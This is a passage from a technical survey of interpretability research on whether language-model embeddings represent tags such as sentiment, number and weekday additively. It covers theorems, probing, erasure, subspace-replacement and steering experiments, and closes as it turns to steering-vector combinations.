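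The generated texts provide a second argument. The researchers trained a model to predict codes from the requested tags, using only 20 of the 40 tag combinations, and an external classifier checked whether the generated reviews had the right tags. Adding an explicit interaction term didn't improve accuracy on the other 20 combinations. Accuracy was 57.7% with the term and 59.1% without it for GPT-2 Medium, and 60.2% with it and 69.5% without it for LLaMA. This suggests that any interaction is too small or too irregular to learn from 20 combinations. The comparison is not clean, though, because the version without the term was a small non-linear network, which could already represent some interaction.

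It is also unclear how far the result applies to ordinary embeddings. The encoder has a separate part for each tag set and was trained to make the tags readable and the parts dissimilar. If each part responded only to its own tag, the codes would add perfectly by design. Even with this design, the tags differed greatly in how much of their own part of the code they explained. In LLaMA, sentiment explained 67%, cuisine 51%, tense 20% and gender 12%.

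## When tags should add and when they should not

Only some pairs of tags should add. At the last layer, two tags add, apart from any remainder that doesn't affect predictions, exactly when each one multiplies the odds between any two possible next tokens by a factor that doesn't depend on the other tag. Trager and colleagues proved this in 2024 for every model that uses the softmax formula. Other researchers explain linear structure by word statistics, training, the transformer's design or generalisation, and these explanations don't all predict the same kind of structure.

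### Tags as separate pieces of evidence

Let i be the formality of a text and j its sentiment. The two tags act independently on the next token y if the model's probabilities have the form

P(y|i, j) = f(y, i) · g(y, j) · h(i, j).

The factor h is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two tokens:

P(y|i, j) / P(y′|i, j) = [f(y, i) / f(y′, i)] · [g(y, j) / g(y′, j)].

If two symptoms are independent among patients with the same disease, each symptom multiplies the odds of one diagnosis against another by its own factor. Likewise, the condition holds if formality and sentiment are independent among texts that continue with the same token.

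Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. By the softmax formula, the log-odds of y against y′ are ⟨u(i, j), δ⟩, where δ = v(y) − v(y′). Substituting the interaction decomposition for u(i, j) gives

log-odds = ⟨μ, δ⟩ + ⟨a(i), δ⟩ + ⟨b(j), δ⟩ + ⟨r(i, j), δ⟩.

The first term is constant, the second depends only on formality, and the third only on sentiment. The interaction components sum to zero along every row and column of the grid, so the last term can't be a sum of a formality effect and a sentiment effect unless it is zero. The tags therefore act independently if and only if every interaction component is perpendicular to every difference between unembedding vectors.

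Negation is a case where tags should not add. Suppose a model gives these log-odds for *happy* against *sad* as the next word:

| Text | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| The film was good, which made me | 2 |
| The film was not good, which made me | −2 |
| The film was bad, which made me | −2 |
| The film was not bad, which made me | 2 |

The average is zero for *good*, *bad*, the negated sentences and the plain ones, so the choice between *happy* and *sad* depends entirely on the interaction, with no contribution from the single-tag components. A model with additive final embeddings for these two tags could not make the predictions in the table.

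The theorem also covers tags of the next token. For the words *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen*, gender and royalty are independent in a context if the odds of *queen* against *king* equal those of *woman* against *man*. If this is true in enough contexts that the context embeddings span the whole space, the four unembedding vectors form an exact parallelogram, so the equality holds in every context. But in a text about chess, the odds of *queen* against *king* have little to do with the odds of *woman* against *man*. The vectors of a model that predicts chess commentary well should therefore deviate somewhat from the parallelogram.

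In its general form, the theorem divides all the tags of the text and the next token into three groups, A, B and C. The text embedding has a component u_I for each set I of tags, and the unembedding vector has a component v_J for each set J. A and B are independent given C exactly when ⟨u_I, v_J⟩ = 0 for every pair in which I and J together include a tag from A and a tag from B, excluding pairs with the mean unembedding vector. These inner products are between text embeddings and unembedding vectors, so they stay the same under the change of coordinates that makes angles between two unembedding vectors arbitrary.

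When two tags are independent given a third, they can satisfy a weaker kind of additivity, in which their effects add within each value of the third tag but may differ between values. For example, formality and sentiment might add among restaurant reviews and also among letters of complaint, but shift the embedding by different vectors in each. The four combinations of formality and sentiment would form a parallelogram for each type of text, but the sides of one would not be parallel to those of the other. A test that ignored the type of text would then detect an interaction between formality and sentiment.

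### Interactions that don't affect the predictions

The theorem requires the interaction to be perpendicular to differences between unembedding vectors, but the interaction can still be nonzero. Suppose two tags act independently on the odds among ten possible answers. The differences between those answers' unembedding vectors span at most nine dimensions. In a model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, that leaves at least 4,087 dimensions where an interaction of any size could lie without affecting those odds.

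The interaction has to be zero only if the differences span the whole space. A full vocabulary normally does this, but then the tags must act independently on the odds of every token, including tokens irrelevant to both tags. This condition is demanding, and the theorem doesn't bound the interaction when the condition holds only approximately. If all the token vectors have nearly the same component in some direction, a large interaction along that direction will barely change any odds.

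Trager and colleagues accounted for this in an experiment by projecting the embeddings onto the differences between unembedding vectors before measuring additivity. They trained a small transformer to predict a third symbol from two others, each with ten possible values. When the two input symbols were independent given the third in the data, the projected embeddings were additive, as the theorem predicts. They were already roughly additive before training, because each symbol had its own token.

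Two variations separate the effect of the data from this head start. In one, the researchers shuffled the pairs of symbols so that the independent factors no longer matched the tokens. The additive structure was absent at first and emerged during training. In the other, the data had no independent factors, and training destroyed the rough initial additivity. This is good evidence that the probabilities a model must learn can create or remove additivity, though only for a tiny model trained on artificial data.

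The theorem covers only the final embeddings. It doesn't determine which tags are independent in real text, and it doesn't describe training. The theorem holds even for a model that predicts badly, because it relates the embeddings to whatever probabilities the model produces.

### Independent effects on word co-occurrence

A similar argument explains why word vectors add. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes each word by a list of binary attributes, such as royal or not royal, and assumes that each attribute affects the word's context independently. Under this assumption, the ratio of two words' actual co-occurrence rate to the rate expected by chance is a product with one factor per attribute.

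For example, suppose a match in gender or royalty multiplies this ratio by 1.5 and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.5. With a royal, male context word such as *prince*, the four words have these ratios:

| Word | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| king | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| queen | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| man | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| woman | 0.25 | −1.39 |

The ratio for *king* exceeds that for *queen* by 1.5, while the ratio for *man* exceeds that for *woman* by only 0.5. The logarithms differ by 1.10 in both cases. Word vectors that reproduce the logarithms are therefore exactly additive in the model, however strong the attributes are. Vectors that reproduce the raw ratios are nearly additive only if the attributes have weak effects of similar strength and the vectors have few dimensions. With more dimensions, the vectors start to encode interactions, which are products of attributes.

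Korchinski and colleagues' results on Wikipedia text matched this prediction. They built vectors for 10,000 words and tested them on a standard set of 19,544 analogies. Vectors based on logarithms did better than those based on raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off instead of falling as the number of dimensions grew.

Real vocabularies lack words for most combinations of attributes, but the model seems robust to this. In a simulation with 12 attributes, the researchers kept only 15% of the 4,096 possible words and added noise to the statistics, and analogies still worked very well. In the Wikipedia data, they also deleted the co-occurrence counts of all word pairs that exemplify an analogy, such as *king* with *queen*, and accuracy hardly fell. The way *king* and *queen* co-occur with other words contains enough information about gender to complete the analogy.

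The model gives each word one fixed list of attributes, so it cannot represent hierarchies or distinguish the two meanings of *bank*. It also describes only fixed word vectors, so it does not guarantee that a language model's layers preserve the additivity of those vectors.

### What gradient descent adds

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives an explanation based on training. In its model, a text determines some binary concepts and leaves others open, and the next token then determines them all. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but leaves gender open.

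Some texts leave gender open. If the log-odds of the male word against the female word are the same in all such texts and for every pair of words, the step from *king* to *queen* has the same inner product with each text's embedding as the step from *man* to *woman*. The two steps must then have the same projection onto the span of those embeddings, though they may differ outside it.

Texts that specify gender have a different effect. After "She is the", *king* should have a probability close to zero, which requires a large inner product. Training keeps pushing the vectors further apart, and gradient descent on this kind of problem tends towards the direction that separates the two groups of texts by the widest margin. Since the two groups are the same for every pair of words, all the pairs' steps turn towards that direction. Jiang and colleagues proved this for a simplified loss function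 and one concept at a time, in the limit of infinite training.

This proof gives parallel steps but not steps of equal length, so an interaction between the tags can remain.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, steps for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 or more. In LLaMA-2, steps for the same concept were more similar than steps for different concepts, but much less similar than in the simulations. The simulated concepts were also nearly perpendicular even when they were statistically dependent, so a right angle between two tags is weak evidence that their concepts are independent.

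Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, explain why training may stop short of parallel steps. They studied a network that processes red and blue squares and circles. Let S be the vector for shape and R the interaction between shape and colour. The step from circle to square is then 2(S + R) for red shapes and 2(S − R) for blue ones. If S and R are perpendicular, the cosine between the steps is

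(‖S‖² − ‖R‖²) / (‖S‖² + ‖R‖²).

For a two-layer linear network, they solved the whole course of training. Let ν be the strength of the interaction relative to shape, measured by squared length, with one value for the inputs and one for the targets the network has to produce. The cosine ends at

(1 − √(ν_input · ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_input · ν_target)).

It reaches 1 if either the inputs or the targets contain no interaction. If ν is 0.25 for both, it ends at 0.6. A fully trained network can therefore keep an interaction because the data contain one.

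The exact solution assumes a symmetrical dataset and an output layer that is always at its optimum. Yang and colleagues also proved that, in very wide networks, two common non-linear functions make the steps less parallel. They found the same effect in the language model Gemma 4, where skipping the non-linear functions helped linear probes generalise. This suggests that an embedding can look more or less additive depending on where in a layer one reads it.

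### Linear readouts inside the transformer

Another proposed explanation concerns the design of transformers. The unembedding matrix is linear, and so is the part of attention that copies information from one position to another. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that any feature that passes through such a linear map must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. They call this the Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem.

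The theorem assumes most of its conclusion. It applies to features for which some fixed vector w satisfies

⟨w, u(x)⟩ = a number that depends only on the feature's value

for every text x. This means that the feature is already linearly readable. Two texts with the same value can then differ only at right angles to w, and the subspace follows from that.

In the earlier table of six invented texts, sentiment met this condition but was neither confined nor additive. The theorem can explain why one probe direction works across contexts, but it doesn't imply that tags add.

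In a more informative experiment from the paper, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, while a linear probe on the same embeddings reached about 20%. In some runs, the numbers formed the circular pattern that earlier researchers had found in models with linear output layers, and the probe succeeded in those runs. A model can therefore solve problems without making the answers linearly readable in its embeddings if its output layer is non-linear.

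Attention also decides which positions to copy from by multiplying two embeddings and applying a non-linear function. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used only this way may not obey the theorem. They also leave open when a feature needs one direction and when it needs several.

### Generalising to unseen combinations

The strongest conclusion comes from an argument about generalisation. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from three requirements for linear classifiers trained on a model's embeddings:

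- **Divisibility:** the classifiers can represent every combination of tags.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on some combinations are correct on all of them.
- **Stability:** training on a different valid set of combinations gives the same probabilities for every input.

They proved that, for tags with two values, these requirements force the embeddings to be exactly additive, with the steps for different tags at right angles. The proof works whether the valid training sets are all those with just over half of the combinations, or all those made up of one combination and the combinations that differ from it in a single tag.

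The four texts from the section on measuring additivity show how a classifier can fail on a combination of tags it wasn't trained on. Their embeddings are (4, 4) for formal positive, (4, 0) for formal negative, (0, 4) for informal positive and (0, 2) for informal negative. A horizontal line at height 3 separates the positive texts from the negative ones. Suppose we train a linear classifier on only three of the texts and choose the boundary with the widest margin, as gradient descent does in the long run. If we leave out the informal negative text, the boundary is at height 2, and that text lies on it, so the classifier can't tell whether it is positive or negative. If we leave out the formal positive text instead, the boundary is at height 3. If the tags added, the informal negative text would be at (0, 0), and the boundary would be at height 2 whichever text we left out.

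More generally, the proof shows that if every valid training set must give the same probabilities, all examples must lie equally close to the sentiment boundary. Changing a text's formality then can't move it towards or away from that boundary, so the formality step is at right angles to the sentiment step. The right angle depends on Euclidean distance because gradient descent uses that distance to find the widest margin. This justifies the choice of inner product better than convention does, but only for classifiers trained this way.

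Stability is much more demanding than accuracy. If a model classified every new combination correctly but its probabilities changed slightly after each retraining, the theorem would not apply. Uselis and colleagues present stability as an idealisation. Their theory also holds the embeddings fixed while the classifiers change, whereas developers usually train a model once on a single dataset.

The predictions were tested on vision encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, using images with known combinations of properties such as shape, size and colour. An additive model explained 40% to 60% of the variance in the directions the probes used, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline, and every encoder beat the baseline on each dataset. Steps for different properties had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Encoders with more additive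 embeddings also classified unseen combinations more accurately.

These results show partial factorisation in image models, but they are not direct evidence about language models. The correlation may also partly reflect that better encoders are better in several ways at once. The encoders generalise to some extent with only about half of their variance explained, so useful generalisation does not require exact additivity.

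### Days of the week

The values of a tag set can occupy a small subspace without being related additively. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. Months also form a circle.

They found the circles with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilt the embeddings from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. They call a shape irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into two statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Unlike a map of places, which can split into latitude and longitude, a circle can't split into independent coordinates because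 its horizontal coordinate restricts the vertical one to two values.

No fixed vector t can be added to every day's embedding to give the next day's. Adding t seven times would lead from Monday back to Monday, which would make 7t zero and therefore t zero. If the days are evenly spaced around a circle, the step to the next day is a rotation of 360/7 degrees, or about 51.

The circular arrangement of weekdays is consistent with the claim that they occupy a linear subspace, since a circle lies in a plane. Engels and colleagues agree that such features are linear in this sense. Each day can also have its own vector that adds to the vectors of other tags. But the circle does rule out representing the tag set with one direction, or a relation between its values with one offset.

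If the unembedding vectors of the seven days lie in a plane, this limits what the last layer can predict. If they formed a regular circle, for example, no embedding could make Monday and Thursday likely but Tuesday and Wednesday unlikely. Controlling all seven probabilities independently requires six dimensions, as in the simplex theorem of Park and colleagues. The days can therefore form a circle in the middle of the network and be arranged differently at the output.

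In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether the space between the days has a meaning. Engels and colleagues had reported that early times of day move a weekday's embedding towards the previous day and late ones towards the next. Gupta and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days, and read the embedding at the weekday. They found the same shifts, but none exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

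Time and day seem to add very well, at least in the three directions with the most variance. Differences between clock times accounted for 99% of the variance along the first direction. The next two directions formed the weekday plane, where differences between days accounted for 96% of the variance. Almost none of the variation between clock times (0.2%) lay in this plane. Interactions between time and day can therefore make up at most 1% of the variance along the first direction and 4% in the plane. By chance, adding a time effect and a day effect would explain about 18% of the variance on a 22×7 grid.

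The researchers also moved embeddings in an early layer around the circle in small, equal steps. Steps near a day had little effect on later layers, while steps between days had a strong effect. In nearly 50,000 excerpts from web pages, the embeddings clustered around the seven days, with none in between. When the researchers replaced the day at the end of an excerpt, they found that the preceding text shifts all seven days together without rotating them, which is roughly what adding a context vector to a day vector would produce. The circle therefore looks like seven discrete tags, and the curve between them may not represent anything in the model.

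### Storing tags by magnitude

Some networks don't give each tag set its own subspace. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) trained small recurrent networks to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. These networks read one token at a time and keep a single vector as their memory. Those with 48 or 64 memory units learned only one solution, which encodes a token's position in the size of its contribution to the memory instead of the direction.

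Decimal numbers work in a similar way. In 0.35, the tenths digit is 3 and the hundredths digit is 5, but both are distances along the same line. One can recover the 5 by reading the 3 and subtracting 0.3. No linear function of the number gives the hundredths digit, because that digit runs from 0 to 9 again for every value of the tenths digit.

In this idealised version, the number is still an exact sum of the two positions' contributions, 0.3 + 0.05, even though they share one dimension. Additivity doesn't guarantee that each tag has its own subspace or that a linear probe can read the tag.

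The larger networks, with 128 to 1,024 units, learned to store the token at each position in its own linear subspace. The small networks seem to have used magnitude because they lacked room for separate subspaces. Language models have thousands of dimensions but also far more to store, so the result shows that magnitude-based codes are possible, but not how common they are in language models.

### Two recent tests of non-linearity

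Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, looked for concepts in language models without assuming that concepts are directions. They used nine model versions from the GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Tulu families. For each layer, they took embeddings at 100,000 token positions, compressed them to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a non-linear method, and grouped them into dense clusters. They treated each cluster as a concept, to which a token could partially belong.

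They then compared layers by whether the same pairs of tokens were clustered together. Neighbouring layers should match best, and they almost always did, but standard linear comparisons found this nearly as often. The clusters distinguished neighbouring layers more clearly. The best-matching neighbour was 2.5 standard deviations above a layer's average match, compared with 1.9 for a method based on principal components and 1.3 for another standard linear measure.

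This is useful for comparing models, but it is little evidence that the concepts are non-linear. The method would find clusters even if every tag had its own mean and the means added exactly. The researchers didn't start from known tags or compare a linear and a non-linear description of the same tag. They scaled every embedding to length one, which can turn an exact parallelogram into an irregular shape. Typically, more than half of the tokens belonged to no cluster.

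Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, tested known relations between words, such as singular and plural or country and language. They define a relation as linear if there are two matrices L and R such that, for words with embeddings e₁ and e₂,

Le₁ + Re₂ = 0

exactly when the words are related. This is much broader than a constant offset. If e₂ is a rotation of e₁, as with the next day of the week, one can choose L as the rotation and R as minus the identity matrix.

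The researchers tested 40 relations, each with at least 100 related pairs. They looked for matrices that make the left-hand side small for related pairs but keep its squared length at least 1 for unrelated pairs. The table shows the resulting average squared length for related pairs.

| Type of relation | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, such as plurals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
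| Derivation, such as adding a suffix | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic, such as country and language | 0.470 | 0.469 | 0.455 |
| Lexical, such as part and whole | 0.920 | 0.814 | 0.836 |

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that these models encode grammatical relations almost perfectly linearly. But the zero errors they report may not depend on grammar. The derivational relations had 101 to 202 related pairs each, and joining the two GloVe vectors of a pair gives 600 numbers. The pairs therefore leave at least 398 dimensions free, and matrices that use only those dimensions give zero for every related pair. Randomly pairing 100 words with 100 others would normally give zero error too. The researchers also gave random vectors to words missing from GloVe's vocabulary, and the error was still zero.

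The larger errors also have an explanation that doesn't depend on the embeddings. Suppose the related pairs include Canada and English, Canada and French, and Australia and English. If the equation holds for all three, adding the second and third equations and subtracting the first shows that it also holds for Australia and French, which are unrelated. So no embedding could give zero error. Relations in which words have several partners often contain this pattern, which probably explains much of the similarity in errors across the three models.

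The paper doesn't report errors for held-out or shuffled pairs. Fitting the matrices on some pairs of singular and plural nouns and testing them on others would show whether the relation generalises. Repeating the test with shuffled partners would show how much of the result comes from having so many dimensions.

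## Testing whether the model uses the subspace

A tag can be perfectly readable from an embedding even if the model never uses it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that takes one number s, computes the embedding x = (s, 0, s), and outputs 2x₂ + x₃, which equals s. We can read s from x₁, but the output doesn't depend on x₁.

Suppose s is 1 for plural and −1 for singular. A probe can read the tag perfectly from either the first number or the third, but the first has no effect on the output. The second number is always zero, so a probe can learn nothing from it, yet changing it would move the output twice as far as the same change to the third. Probing alone can't distinguish the first number from the third. That requires changing the embedding during the computation and observing the output.

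### Three ways to change an embedding

Let P be the projection onto a tag subspace, and let x′ be the embedding of another text with a different value of the tag. Researchers can erase the component of x that lies in the subspace, replace it with the corresponding component of x′, or add a steering vector t to x with strength α. The table shows each operation applied to the plural embedding in the tiny network.

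| Intervention | Formula | New embedding | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | x | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| erase the first number | (I − P)x | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| erase the third number | (I − P)x | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| replace the third number | (I − P)x + Px′ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| add −1 to the second number | x + αt | (1, −1, 1) | −1 |

Erasure tests whether the model needs something in the subspace. If erasing it does no more damage than erasing a random subspace of the same size, the test gives no evidence that the model uses the tag from that layer on. The model may still have used the tag earlier, or it may have a second copy elsewhere. If the damage is greater, the cause could be the loss of a correlated tag. Erasure also doesn't show which output goes with which value, since the 0 in the table is neither singular nor plural.

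If the model uses the subspace, replacing one tag value with another should change the output to match the new value and leave everything unrelated to the tag unchanged. This prediction is more specific than the one for erasure, so a successful replacement is better evidence than a successful erasure. However, the replacement may have changed the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

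Adding a vector requires the least knowledge about the text, because one doesn't need to know the text's current tag. However, it also gives the weakest evidence about where the model stores the tag. In the last row of the table, for example, adding a direction that never carries information about number steers the network to "singular".

### Erasing tags from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made the classic comparison between the information a probe can extract and the information the model uses. They trained linear probes for six tag sets on BERT's final-layer embeddings. They then erased each tag by repeated probing, an older method that LEACE improved on, and had BERT predict words from the erased embeddings. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

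BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly before any erasure. That is high because it could see the words it had to predict.

| Tag set | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, tag erased | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| syntactic relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
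| named-entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| end of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

In experiments by Elazar and colleagues, a probe could detect with 85% accuracy whether a word starts a phrase, compared with 59% for a constant guess, but erasing this information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. A probe could detect part of speech about as accurately, but erasing that hurt predictions a lot. The researchers found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure (p = 0.87), and concluded that a probe's success in detecting a tag doesn't imply that the model uses it.

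The phrase boundaries support that conclusion well, but the correlation adds little support. With only six tag sets, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation also depends on how one measures importance. Syntactic relations look the most important because word accuracy falls by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions from a 768-dimensional embedding lowers it by 82 points. If one instead measures importance by the difference between the last two columns, the rank correlation rises to about 0.6.

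The researchers also tested whether the erasure had removed more than the tag. They gave the model the correct tags as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% for coarse parts of speech but only to 74% for syntactic relations, so erasing syntactic relations had also deleted other information. LEACE would need to remove at most 40 directions for the 41 syntactic relations, which makes this problem much less severe today.

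Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. It also seems to use them slightly when predicting hidden words, its main training task. Accuracy on hidden words fell from 57.7% to 56.2% when the researchers erased the information about where phrases end, and to 57.3% when they erased random directions instead. A tag that is useless to a model for one prediction can therefore still be somewhat useful for another.

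### Replacing the number of a verb

Guerner and colleagues used both erasure and replacement to study verb number (singular or plural). They used LEACE to estimate a one-dimensional subspace in the final embeddings of GPT-2 Large and Llama 2. They measured information about number through the words the model predicts rather than by training a probe, so their results concern what the output layer can use.

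The two components of an embedding are normally correlated, because they come from the same text. To remove this correlation, the researchers combined the component inside the subspace with remainders from unrelated texts. If the predicted verb's number still depended on the remainder, then the remainder itself had to contain information about number. They defined four measures, each of which would ideally be 1:

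- Erasure is the share of the information about number that is absent from the remainder.
- Encapsulation is the share that the subspace holds by itself.
- Containment is the share of the information about the next word, apart from its number, that is absent from the subspace.
- Stability is the share of this other information that the remainder preserves.

| Tag and model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
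|---|---|---|---|---|
| verb number, GPT-2 Large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| verb number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

One direction holds about half of the information about verb number, and the rest of the embedding holds a little less than a quarter. The remaining information is lost when components from different texts are combined. This loss doesn't prove that the components interact, because information need not add up even when log-odds do. But the result doesn't support the strict claim that a single direction contains all the information about number. Results for sentiment in restaurant reviews varied more, with erasure scores from 0.29 to 0.84 depending on the model and the aspect of the visit.

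For the replacement test, the researchers took texts such as "The kids", which should be followed by *walk* rather than *walks*. They replaced each text's component in the number subspace with components from many texts of a chosen number, then averaged the resulting predictions. The replacement succeeded if the model gave the chosen number's verb form a higher probability than the other form. This happened almost as often as the unmodified models chose the grammatical form, so a subspace with only half of the measurable information was enough to control the choice of verb form.

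The method failed for gender in French, where replacing the component worked even less well than erasing it. Guerner and colleagues attribute the failure to the French model, which is smaller and was trained on less data than the English ones.

The success with English verbs is good evidence that the output layer uses the direction, but weak evidence about how the model computes number, because the intervention comes after the last layer. At that point, the odds of *walks* against *walk* depend on a single inner product, so any replacement that changes the embedding enough along the right direction must change the choice. The same test in an earlier layer is more demanding, because the remaining layers have to carry the new value forward.

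### A swap can open an unused pathway

The tiny network is mainly meant to show how replacement can mislead. The diagonal direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies halfway between the axes of the first and second numbers. If we replace the plural embedding's component along this diagonal with the singular embedding's, (1, 0, 1) becomes (0, −1, 1) and the output changes from 1 to −1, so the diagonal appears to store the tag.

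The diagonal combines two unrelated directions. The first number lies along a direction that Makelov and colleagues call disconnected, because it distinguishes singular from plural but can't affect the output. The second lies along one they call dormant, because it can affect the output but never varies. The swap writes part of the difference in the first number into the second. Erasure along the diagonal is also misleading, since it gives (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0, as if the tag had vanished.

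They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people and stop just before the recipient's name. In one, Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, so the correct next word is *Mary*. Earlier research had found that attention components in layers 7 and 8 pass on information about which name came first, and that later attention components use it to copy the right name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between them but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

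The researchers searched for a direction with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find the subspace whose replacement best changes the output as intended. They searched once in the embedding after layer 8 and once inside that layer's feed-forward part. They then swapped components between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how much of the preference for the correct name each swap removed, measured in log-odds, and how often the model then predicted the wrong name. A removal above 100% means the average preference reversed.

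| What they swapped | Preference removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| direction in the feed-forward part | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same, without its disconnected component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| the entire feed-forward vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| direction in the embedding | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same, without its disconnected component | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| the entire embedding | 123.6% | 54.8% |

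The direction in the feed-forward part behaves like the diagonal. Swapping it alone has a clear effect, but swapping the whole vector that contains it has none of the intended effect. Removing the disconnected component also eliminates most of the direction's effect. Such components are easy to find there because a matrix compresses the feed-forward part's 3,072 numbers to 768 before they reach the rest of the model, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no influence on later computation. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require the layer to have learned anything about name order.

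The direction in the embedding passed the same tests. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that the name-copying components are most sensitive to. Replacing values in the embedding between layers is safer because everything the model has computed at that position must pass through it, so the original value can't bypass the intervention from an earlier component, as it can when one intervenes only in the feed-forward part.

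### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" and dispute both the test and the experiments.

They first apply the test to the tiny network, where the third number is the one direction that both sides regard as genuine. When they remove the part of it that the output ignores, a swap along what remains has only 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject this direction. The same calculation gives 40% for the diagonal, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order.

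This loss occurs because the remaining vector is shorter than length one. Rescaling it to length one restores the full effect of both directions, because the network's output depends on only one direction and both remainders lie along it. Wu and colleagues incorrectly say that rescaling would increase the loss. With or without rescaling, the test can't separate a genuine direction from a misleading one in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward part can affect the embedding along up to 768 directions.

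They argue more broadly that embeddings naturally vary along directions that the next component ignores, so a real representation of a tag may have a disconnected part and shouldn't be dismissed for that reason. Makelov and colleagues accept that the roles in the tiny network are partly a matter of choice, since rotating its three coordinates can make the diagonal the genuine direction. But they argue that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix a layer's internal vector with the embedding that bypasses the layer, which is a much less natural description of the model.

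Wu and colleagues also consider the effect in GPT-2 too small to count as a discovery. The model solves more than 90% of these problems, so they interpret a success rate of 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. The log-odds measure can also exaggerate the effect. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the swap has removed half of the preference without changing the answer. In their original paper, Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of concern by pointing out that several components usually contribute to the same task, so three effects of this size could together change the answer.

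In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues changed facts that GPT-2 XL recalls, such as the city where it places the Eiffel Tower. They found a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction may only make the model give a particular answer, and that it should be tested on facts not used to find it. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, because its test sentences had different names, objects, places and templates from the sentences used to find the direction.

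The two groups mostly agree about the model. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, swaps in the embedding after layer 8 succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with about 4% for swaps in the feed-forward part. They traced most of the improvement to the attention part of layer 8. The groups disagree about how much the method is at fault. A researcher looking only at log-odds could easily have concluded that the feed-forward part stores name order, so it seems wise to compare every subspace swap with a swap of the whole vector and to test it on new examples.

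### Adding two vectors at once

Replacement tests one tag at a time. To test whether the model uses tags additively, one can add the vectors for two tags and check whether the output has both properties. At the last layer, the effects on log-odds must add, because log-odds there are inner products with the embedding. At earlier layers, the effects may not add, because the computations that follow are non-linear. The interaction decomposition measures where the model places texts with both tags, while this experiment tests how the sum affects the model's output, so their results can differ.

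The single vectors need to work reliably first. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that their effects vary a lot, and that some may depend on accidental features of the prompt, such as which answer option comes first. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three steering methods, one of which adds vectors, on models from 14 families. In several families, the methods didn't improve the results or made them worse, despite careful tuning.

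*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations in four models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Their vector for a language was the difference between the average embedding of sentences in that language and the average embedding of English sentences. Their vector for conciseness was the difference between the embeddings of prompts with and without an instruction such as "Be concise". They scaled each vector to length one and tried five strengths at each of four layers.

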